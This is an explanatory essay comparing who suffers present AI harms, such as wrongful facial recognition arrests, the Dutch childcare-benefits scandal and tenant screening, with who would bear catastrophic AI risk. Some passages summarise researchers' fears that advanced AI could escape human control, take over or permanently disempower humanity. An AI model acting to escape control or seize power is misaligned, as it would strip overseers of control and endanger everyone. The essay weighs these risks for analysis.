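# Who bears present AI harms and who bears catastrophic AI risk

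## What is the claim about who bears AI's harms and risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Police have arrested the wrong people after faulty facial recognition matches, and automated risk profiles led the Dutch tax authority to accuse innocent families of fraud. AI safety researchers also fear that much more capable systems, which do not yet exist, could escape human control or give a few people overwhelming power, and so kill or subjugate much of humanity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculation and neglected the harm the industry was already causing.

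Critics of AI safety often argue that AI's present harms fall on poor and marginalised people and on the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Present harms are the damage that AI systems, or the work and infrastructure behind them, already do to identifiable people. These critics add that a machine takeover is the one AI danger that would also reach the rich, and that this is why rich people talk about it.

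The claim combines three statements that each need their own evidence: that present harms fall mainly on marginalised people, that a catastrophe would threaten everyone, including the privileged, and that people who worry about catastrophe do so because they are privileged and have little else to fear from AI. We can test the statement about present harms with arrest records and audits of benefit decisions. We can learn something about catastrophes from past pandemics and famines, though AI caused none of them. The statement about motive is harder to test, and surveys of who worries can only partly do so. It also doesn't follow from the other two, because a danger that threatens everyone threatens poor people as well, and they may have good reason to fear it.

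### How critics have put it

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, made the argument in her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She opened with Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) had by then attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Crawford called this worry a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were building into working systems. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men". She guessed that "perhaps" for them the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who experienced bias already faced threats. When she announced the essay on Twitter, in a post that the account pennmkse reposted, she dropped the "perhaps" and promised to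 explain why billionaires fear such a predator.

Strickland's *Why AI should move slow and fix things* recounts that Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, came to the subject after standard face detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini (2023) discussed existential risk, or "x-risk", in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*. She wants AI kept out of weapons because weapons kill, but she does not think that AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents. The dangers she listed were software that misidentifies people as criminal suspects, police robots, and self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly. When Strickland asked her about superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said the x-risk that concerned her was being "excoded", her word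 for being harmed by AI systems. She included death by autonomous weapons and slow death through lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity.

Buolamwini holds that anyone can be excoded, not only marginalised people. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the fight for algorithmic justice* (2023), she named three people whom police had falsely arrested because of AI (Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid) and said that no one is immune. Her example was a US Transportation Security Administration plan to make face scans the default identity check at more than 400 airports, which would affect air passengers, who are not, as a group, the poorest Americans. Her position supports the idea that present harms fall unequally, but counts against the idea that catastrophe is the only AI danger well-off people have to fear.

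Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, linked present harm and privilege most directly. The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces her words from an interview with the magazine *Slate*. She said AI systems already threaten or shape the existence of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not count until it reaches that person. Her argument is about priorities and does not depend on anyone's motives. It counts against putting off work on present harms, but has much less force against someone who wants to work on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

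Whittaker has also applied the point to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology. She told Fast Company that he had not shown up when Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others took real risks to challenge the industry at a much earlier stage of their careers. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Whittaker said less about privilege in her later statements. In *'My concerns are more about people, institutions than the tech'* (Davies, 2023), an interview at that year's Web Summit in Lisbon, she said her fears were about the handful of large corporations that control AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes her closing speech at the same conference in November 2025 as saying, in effect, that AI is already killing "us" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.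 The quotation is second-hand and its wording unconfirmed. Even if accurate, it is about everybody and does not mention the marginalised. A better documented statement from that month is on a different subject. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reported Whittaker's alarm at what AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, could do to private communication.

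In October 2026 Whittaker told the BBC that fears of AI turning on humanity had no scientific basis and that the nearer danger was careless use. Correio Braziliense's *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026) carried the interview in Portuguese. She linked a US missile strike on a school in Iran that year to Project Maven, the military targeting programme whose contract with Google she had opposed when she worked there. Palantir, which took over the contract, replied that there was no evidence its software was responsible. She also cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented details about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had gone as far as preparing a military response. If the report is right, careless use of a flawed system pushed two nuclear powers towards war. This case is hard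 to class as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk, because the system was already in use but the people in danger were not only the marginalised.

### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

"Catastrophe" can mean several different events, and who would suffer depends on which one is meant. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and humanity can still recover. Their historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The threshold is loose, since the influenza killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the people then alive and qualifies only if one counts everyone it affected as well as the dead. Some of their AI examples, such as mass unemployment or the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, might kill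 few people directly. A catastrophe short of extinction is therefore an event that kills or severely harms a large part of humanity but leaves survivors.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which has its critics, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People could survive a catastrophe of the second kind, for instance under a totalitarian regime that no one could ever remove, which Grey and Segerie include on their list.

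Catastrophic AI risks also include permanent disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of human control over society to either AI systems or a few people who command them. If AI systems take control, their former owners lose it along with everyone else, whereas a small group that keeps command of the systems gains.

A formula from disaster research helps to compare these cases. It defines the burden on a group as the product of the danger, the group's exposure to it (how far its members stand in the danger's path) and the group's vulnerability (how badly a given exposure hurts them, and how poorly they can recover). Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. It would reach 90% of poor people and kill 20% of those it reached, while it would reach 60% of rich people and kill 5% of those. A poor person's chance of dying is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18%, and a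 rich person's is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03%. The catastrophe threatens both, but the poor person's risk is six times as high.

If the event is extinction, exposure and vulnerability are by definition 100% for everyone, so each person, rich or poor, has the full 1% chance of dying. The probability of the event doesn't affect comparisons between rich and poor within the same catastrophe, so two people can disagree greatly about how likely an AI disaster is and still agree about who would suffer most in it. The probability does matter when weighing a possible catastrophe against harm that is happening now.

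### Two replies that pull in opposite directions

Many people who worry about extinction answer the critics by accepting that it would strike everyone and drawing the opposite conclusion. A takeover by AI would be like a full-scale nuclear war, they say, in which privilege would help nobody very much. Everyone includes the worst-off, so preventing extinction protects them too. As an answer to the charge of privilege this works, because it shows that an unprivileged person could share the concern for unprivileged reasons. It does not show that preventing extinction is the best use of effort on that person's behalf. Somebody who has no clinic within reach today may reasonably prefer a clinic. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presses this point against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, under which lowering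 the probability of extinction can outweigh building a hospital. (Longtermists' reasons, whatever their merits, mostly concern people not yet born, so a longtermist's fear of extinction need not be a fear for his own skin.)

Brauner and Chan (2023) reply differently in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that present harms and extinction risk share causes, not that extinction would affect everyone equally. Both had volunteered to collect signatures for a May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they note that most signatories were academics with no job in industry. The first cause they give is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. For example, one health system's algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients,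 on whom less money had been spent. The second is that competition and weak accountability push companies and governments to deploy such systems anyway. Brauner and Chan expect the same two problems to lead to human marginalisation or extinction with far more capable systems, which might come to run the economy and the armed forces. They therefore propose measures meant to address both present harms and extinction risk, including independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and democratic control over computing power and data. They concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

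How far it differs is disputed. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that making it a global priority would draw attention from surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions. They don't discuss whether the people worried about extinction are privileged. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many risks. Rules written for superintelligence may also conflict with other rules. Limits on the open release of AI models, for example, might slow a rogue system but could hinder efforts to make the industry transparent or to prevent monopolies. Where such conflicts arise, there is less of the common ground that Brauner and Chan describe. One of these sceptics is a vice president at Google, so there are comfortable people on both sides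 of the question.

The opposite reply is that a catastrophe would hurt people more the lower they stand in society. New technologies have tended to do this, AI has done it so far, and it is hard to see why a much more powerful AI would be different. The reply is wrong about extinction, which would kill everyone, as its proponents mostly admit. It is plausible for a catastrophe short of extinction, and there it reverses the original charge. If the poor would die in greater numbers, a rich person who works to prevent the catastrophe is protecting the poor more than himself, whatever his reasons. Climate change and pandemics are also worse for the poor, and plenty of well-off people take them seriously, so unequal burdens alone cannot explain who takes up a cause.

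Which reply is better therefore depends on what sort of catastrophe AI is more likely to cause, and nobody has settled that.

### Share of victims and rate of harm

"Falls mainly on marginalised people" can also mean either that marginalised people are more likely to be harmed or that they make up most of those harmed, and the first can be true when the second is false. In an invented example, a city uses an automated system to look for fraud among 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are poor and 9,000 are better off. The system wrongly flags 2% of the poor residents (20 people) and 0.5% of the others (45 people).

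Of the 65 people wrongly flagged, more than two-thirds (45) are not poor, but a poor resident is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as any other resident. The *share of victims* is the proportion of everyone harmed who belong to a group. The *rate of harm* is the proportion of the group that is harmed, and it is the figure to look at when asking whether a system treats people unequally. There are so few poor people in this city that they would have to be wrongly flagged at more than nine times the rate of the others to make up most of the victims. Neither figure measures vulnerability, since the same error may take up one family's afternoon on the telephone and leave another without money for rent.

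Whittaker's list of people at risk included women, who are about half of humanity, along with low-wage workers, disabled people and the inhabitants of whole countries. Together these groups make up most of the people alive. If an AI system harmed people at random, most of its victims would still belong to these groups, so only comparing rates of harm can show whether a system harms them more than others.

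## Do AI errors fall more heavily on Black people and other minorities?

AI errors usually fall more heavily on Black people and other minorities in the systems that researchers have studied most closely, though newer tests of hiring software have had mixed results. In police face recognition, for example, race can affect every step between a suspect's picture and an arrest.

When police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can use facial recognition software to search for the face. The software converts the picture into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces in a database, and returns the most similar ones. An officer or a trained examiner then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Under common police rules, the result is a lead, and officers need other evidence to make an arrest.

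Christopher Gatlin, a Black father of four, spent more than a year in jail after facial recognition software listed him as a possible match for a suspect in an assault. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri, and left him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a detective who had run out of leads uploaded a blurry still of one attacker, whose face a hood and a surgical mask partly hid. The software searched more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several candidates, including Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the scene. When officers showed the guard a photo lineup, he leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer prompted him. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

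### How often the software is wrong

The best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that the three companies had cut their errors on darker-skinned women to 17% or less, but that Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, got about 31% wrong. Neither study tested whether the programs could recognise individuals, so neither shows how often police software picks out the wrong person.

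The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images in 2019. False positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, are the errors that matter most for wrongful arrests. For many of the algorithms that compared pairs of photographs, false positives were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and White faces, so the photographs used for training are probably one cause.

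Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but the gap has not closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's results as of March 2025. Among the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The top system had a false positive rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65, against about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

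These ratios are somewhat uncertain. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and some countries may have worse cameras or more photographs filed under the wrong name, which would look like software error. Estimates for small groups, such as older West African women, are also noisy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, said his company finds a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. He has an interest in a low figure, but he may also know more about ordinary use.

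NIST's tests also use fairly good photographs. Nobody has a large, labelled collection of the grainy surveillance stills that detectives often upload, so nobody knows the error rate or the racial gap for the searches that lead to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that the gap widens as the task gets harder.

### Who is in the database, and whom police search for

Facial recognition software can only return people who are in its database. Gatlin was in the St. Louis system because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. A mugshot database reflects the racial pattern of past arrests, whether or not those arrests were justified.

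Suppose a city has 100,000 Black and 100,000 White residents. Police hold mugshots of 20% of the Black residents and 10% of the White residents, and in one year they search for 200 Black suspects and 100 White suspects. For simplicity, assume the software only confuses people of the same race, with 1.5 false matches per million comparisons for Black faces and one per million for White faces. The searches for Black suspects involve 200 × 20,000, or 4 million, comparisons and produce six false matches. The searches for White suspects involve 100 × 10,000, or 1 million, comparisons and produce one. Even if the software were equally accurate for both races, false matches of Black residents would outnumber those of White residents four to one.

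These numbers are invented, but real disputes have involved the same issue. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Amazon's software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and a disproportionate number were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too loose a setting, and that its mugshot collection might have contained too many people of colour. Even if the second reply means the algorithm may not be at fault, people of colour could still be wrongly matched more often when police search a database with the same imbalance.

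Detroit publishes unusually detailed records of its facial recognition searches. All nine that its police ran in 2025 were for Black males, and only one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Detroit is more than three-quarters Black, so nine out of nine is less striking there than elsewhere. Police ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, then cut back after a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, one of three Black people Detroit officers had arrested after false matches.

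Some facial recognition databases now include many people without an arrest record. Florida's holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, and The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that 221 agencies can search it. Including licence photos puts nearly every driver at some risk of a false match, and makes each search more likely to turn up an innocent lookalike because there are more faces to compare.

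### How police check a match

Much of the harm comes from what officers do after the software suggests a match. The Post obtained usable records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Some officers relied only on their own comparison of the faces. Others showed the candidate's photo to a witness. This isn't a separate check, because the software has already found the person who looks most like the culprit, and a witness who compares that face with five random ones will tend to pick it. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

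Race can also affect how well people check a face recognition match, because people are worse at telling apart faces of a race other than their own. In 2001 Christian Meissner and John Brigham pooled decades of experiments and found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to wrongly recognise a stranger when the face was of another race. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective accepted a match between a bank's security footage and Alain Vizcay Osorio. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that, judging by the images in the court file, the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. Osorio was at work in Nebraska when the man in the footage presented a cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that police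 may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match. The Post had already found four arrests by the same department based on uncorroborated matches.

In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian descent, for a burglary 100 miles from his home. According to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force later conceded that bias in facial recognition technology might have played a part. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that a government assessment had found that the algorithm, which dated from 2020, gave more false positives for Black and Asian faces than for White ones at certain settings.

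Careless checking also affects White people. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a White grandmother in Tennessee, after a false match, and she spent nearly six months in custody. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

Published counts differ mainly because cases keep coming to light. The Post found eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026, probably the Post's eight plus Lipps, whom Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* described as at least the ninth. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler listed fourteen. They left out one of the Post's eight, Jason Vernau, because the software had identified him correctly. He was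 a customer at the bank on the day of a fraud, and police wrongly arrested him. They also added seven people the Post had not included, though police had arrested two of them well before the Post published.

The ACLU's count had risen to 15 by June, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that by September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, put it at 16 or more. The April list omits Osorio and Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whose arrest in Florida appears in Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Adding them brings the total of named cases to 16. Two more cases, in which the software found the right face, would bring it to 18. These are the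 arrests of Vernau and a Florida supermarket manager whose photos a sex offender had sent to an undercover officer as his own.

At least nine of the 16 are Black. The Post identified seven. Yu and Wessler write that "most" of the known cases involve Black people, which means at least eight of fourteen, and Osorio is the ninth. Black people are about 14% of the US population and a little over a quarter of the people US police arrest. If the 16 were a random draw from everyone arrested, we would expect about four to be Black and would see nine or more only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

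But the 16 are not a random sample, because they are people who found a lawyer or a reporter. Most states do not require police to disclose that they used the software, and someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would not be counted. We therefore can't calculate a rate of harm from this count, since nobody knows how many searches or mistaken arrests there have been. We also can't tell how much of the harm comes from bad software and how much from police searching for some groups more than others. The cases do show that people of more than one race are at risk. Seven of the eight people arrested by February 2023 were Black, while the later cases are more mixed, perhaps because police now search licence photos and pictures from social media.

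### Hospitals, dialect and hiring

A system can also disadvantage Black people while accurately predicting what it was designed to predict. The health-care algorithm that Brauner and Chan cite used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital that offered extra care to the patients with the highest scores. The algorithm predicted future costs about equally well for both races, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Selecting patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those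 enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the strongest of the studies outside policing because the researchers had the real scores and medical records. When they and the manufacturer changed what the algorithm predicted, the measured bias fell by 84%.

Language models can treat people differently because of their dialect, even when nobody mentions race. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked the African American English texts to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In an invented murder trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English speakers and 62.1% of the others. When choosing between life imprisonment and death, they chose death for 27.7% of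 the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the others. The newer models gave much more favourable answers when asked directly about African Americans, so training had removed the open prejudice but not the prejudice against the dialect.

No court sentences people this way, and the newest model the study tested was GPT-4, released in 2023, so its results don't show how today's strongest models behave. A 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and others found the same sort of prejudice in more recent models against speakers of German regional dialects, who are not a racial minority.

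Recent tests of AI in hiring give less consistent results. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés, with names randomly assigned to signal race and sex. The models scored Black men lower than equally qualified candidates and women higher, enough to shift the chance of getting a job by 1 to 3 percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested models that included some newer ones and added realistic details, such as the company's name and a limit on how many people it could interview. They found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the wording of the task, so it is too simple to say that AI hiring tools discriminate against Black people.

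### Are the humans any better?

Defenders of these systems often reply that the people they replace are biased too. This is true. Between 2019 and 2021 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, which is about the size of the gap that An and colleagues found in language models. (Some of those employers may already have been using software to sort applications, so this is not a purely human baseline.)

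Some studies have compared human and machine decisions on the same cases. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied job applications to a large US company. An algorithm trained on the firm's past hiring found better candidates than the recruiters did but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A version that also gave weight to kinds of candidates the firm had rarely interviewed beat the recruiters on both quality and diversity. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City and found that an algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, while also reducing the racial disparity in who was jailed. The simulation assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

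Face recognition errors are harder to compare with human errors. Since 1989, 986 US exonerations have involved mistaken witnesses, far more than the known wrongful arrests from software, and good software is often better than people at matching faces. But in those arrests, police used the software to choose which face to show a witness, not to replace the witness, which combined the errors of both.

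Combining human and AI judgement can also make people more biased. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job candidates, some with the help of a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI or an unbiased one chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges who received risk scores, by contrast, overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

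## Are poor people harmed more by automated decisions?

Automated decisions about welfare and rental housing harm poor people more than others, mostly because better-off people rarely face them. The evidence on credit is mixed, since some automated lenders have approved people banks would have turned away.

### How income changes exposure

Someone who rents, claims benefits and borrows small sums goes through far more checks than a homeowner with savings. Suppose every automated check wrongly refuses 2% of people, rich or poor. Someone who goes through one check a year then has a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, while someone who goes through ten has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, one wrong entry in a credit file can cause repeated refusals, so the errors would affect fewer people but harm each of them more.

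Poorer people also find it harder to spot and challenge mistakes. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2023 found that Americans with more education recognised many more everyday uses of AI, though it did not cover benefit or tenant scores. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A family that lives on benefits also can't easily wait months for an appeal.

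### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit that covers a larger share of the cost for people on low incomes. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications for possible errors and fraud. The authority admitted that since at least March 2016 a low income had raised an applicant's score and a high income had lowered it, NL Times reported. The model also used citizenship, and Amnesty International found that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The model learned some of its warning signs from data.

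Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how an official reviewed the flagged applications without being told why the model had picked them. The tax authority could stop payments while it investigated. If it found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, and the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Parents the authority classed as fraudsters could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

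*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an account of a court judgment on the partisan news site Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a mother who faced more than €200,000 in recoveries and withheld payments over eight benefit years. Some of the recovery was justified. The authority also deducted the debt from her rent and healthcare benefits, and a seizure of her wages in 2017, which lasted until 2022, left her with €1,359 a month out of a gross €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. By September 2025 she had received €197,092 in compensation, all of which she says went on debts. A court in The Hague has since ruled that the state must also compensate her three children, though it called the family exceptional. Her salary was not a poverty wage, so the recoveries also reached at least some middle-income families.

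A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the families. *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), from the Dutch government's website, reports that about 69,000 people applied for compensation and the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. They received just over €40,000 each on average. Some 19,000 had also asked for further damages, such as for a lost house or job, but only 3,300 of them had been paid by March 2026. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), from Hart van Nederland, reported that one of the two bodies that handle these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to settle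 at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027.

The 43,000 figure is probably too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people who had worked closely on the assessments told NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that this had delayed help for the real ones. If they are right, at most about 23,000 of the recognised parents were real victims, though other victims may never have applied.

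These figures don't show how many families the model picked out, because compensation depends on how the authority treated a parent, not on how it came to suspect them. The authority also found suspects without the model. In the case that helped bring the scandal to light, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used the same childminding agency. The model helped officials decide whom to suspect, but people wrote the rules that turned a small error into a ruinous debt.

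### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to mid-2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code, the list of variables, the handbook for the city's data scientists and finally the model itself, which the city handed over when it faced possible court action. With the model, the reporters could change one detail about an invented person and see how the model's score changed.

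The model used 315 inputs on each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports, these included age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, marital status and caseworkers' subjective judgements. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch raised a person's score. The city had trained the model on the records of people it had already investigated, who were not a random sample of recipients, so the model could repeat investigators' past focus on some groups.

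These inputs explain which welfare recipients the model flagged. Poor people as a group came under suspicion because the model scored only people on welfare, so it could not flag a well-paid resident however dishonest their tax return was. An audit for racial or sex bias, which compares error rates among recipients, would not detect this.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for flagging new welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports had the city's results broken down by age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so the city adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch applicants and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

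### Renting a home in the United States

Nine in ten US landlords use automated tenant screening, and over a third follow its recommendation without human review, according to *Populist Candidates Need More Tech Policy* (Hassard and McElroy, 2026), which argues for regulating the industry. The screening companies score applicants on credit reports, criminal records and eviction filings, and some of this data is poor. Hassard and McElroy cite a study of 3.6 million eviction records in 12 states, in which about 22% were ambiguous about how the case ended. In Washington, D.C., 94.5% of eviction filings do not lead to an eviction, but the filing can still count against the tenant. A rejected applicant may pay another $40 or so in fees for each new application.

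Amanda Gomez, a career educator in Harlem, New York, had to look for a new home in 2025 after her landlord raised the rent by $500 a month. Bankrate's *Complaints of housing discrimination are rising. But no one's there to listen* (2026) reports that she sent in hundreds of applications, heard nothing back from most of them and got fifteen rejections. Landlords cited her and her partner's credit scores, although she says they met or exceeded the requirements. She saw the same apartments advertised again and suspected racial discrimination. Applicants like her can't tell whether a scoring program, a landlord's prejudice or ordinary competition caused a rejection. The federal housing department, which investigates complaints of housing discrimination, has lost many of its staff.

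A lawsuit against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, concerned a score that gave no weight to housing vouchers, a defect that could hurt only people poor enough to qualify for one. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a voucher under which the government would pay much of her rent, but she scored 324 when the landlord wanted 443, and the managers told her they took no appeals. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside body had validated the score.

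### Robodebt and the line between AI and automation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, told welfare recipients they had been overpaid and demanded the money back. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. Suppose, under simplified rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging turns her income into A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to nothing, so she gets a bill for A$6,500 that she does not owe. Someone with a steady wage would get no false debt, because the average would equal their actual income each fortnight.

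Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the poorest in the country, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. A royal commission found that officials went ahead with it although they knew it was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing the total for refunds, cancelled debts and damages to about A$2.4 billion. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

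Robodebt does not belong in a count of AI harms. TRT World calls it a "faulty automated algorithm", and the word "algorithm" is correct, but the program learned nothing from data and predicted nothing. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistakes more slowly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, includes it anyway. Counting it makes the total AI harm to poor people far larger, because Robodebt had about ten times as many victims as the Dutch state has recognised, and nearly all of them had claimed welfare. It is still good evidence that governments try out cheap, automated enforcement on people who depend on them for money, and they may well do the same with AI.

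### US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relies largely on software to select which claims to audit for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and moderate-income workers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked part of the result against records of self-reported race.

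"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The overall audit rate was only 0.54%, so the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers and about 0.4% of everyone else. Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit at a higher rate, but that does not explain the gap, because among claimants alone the IRS audited Black people at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

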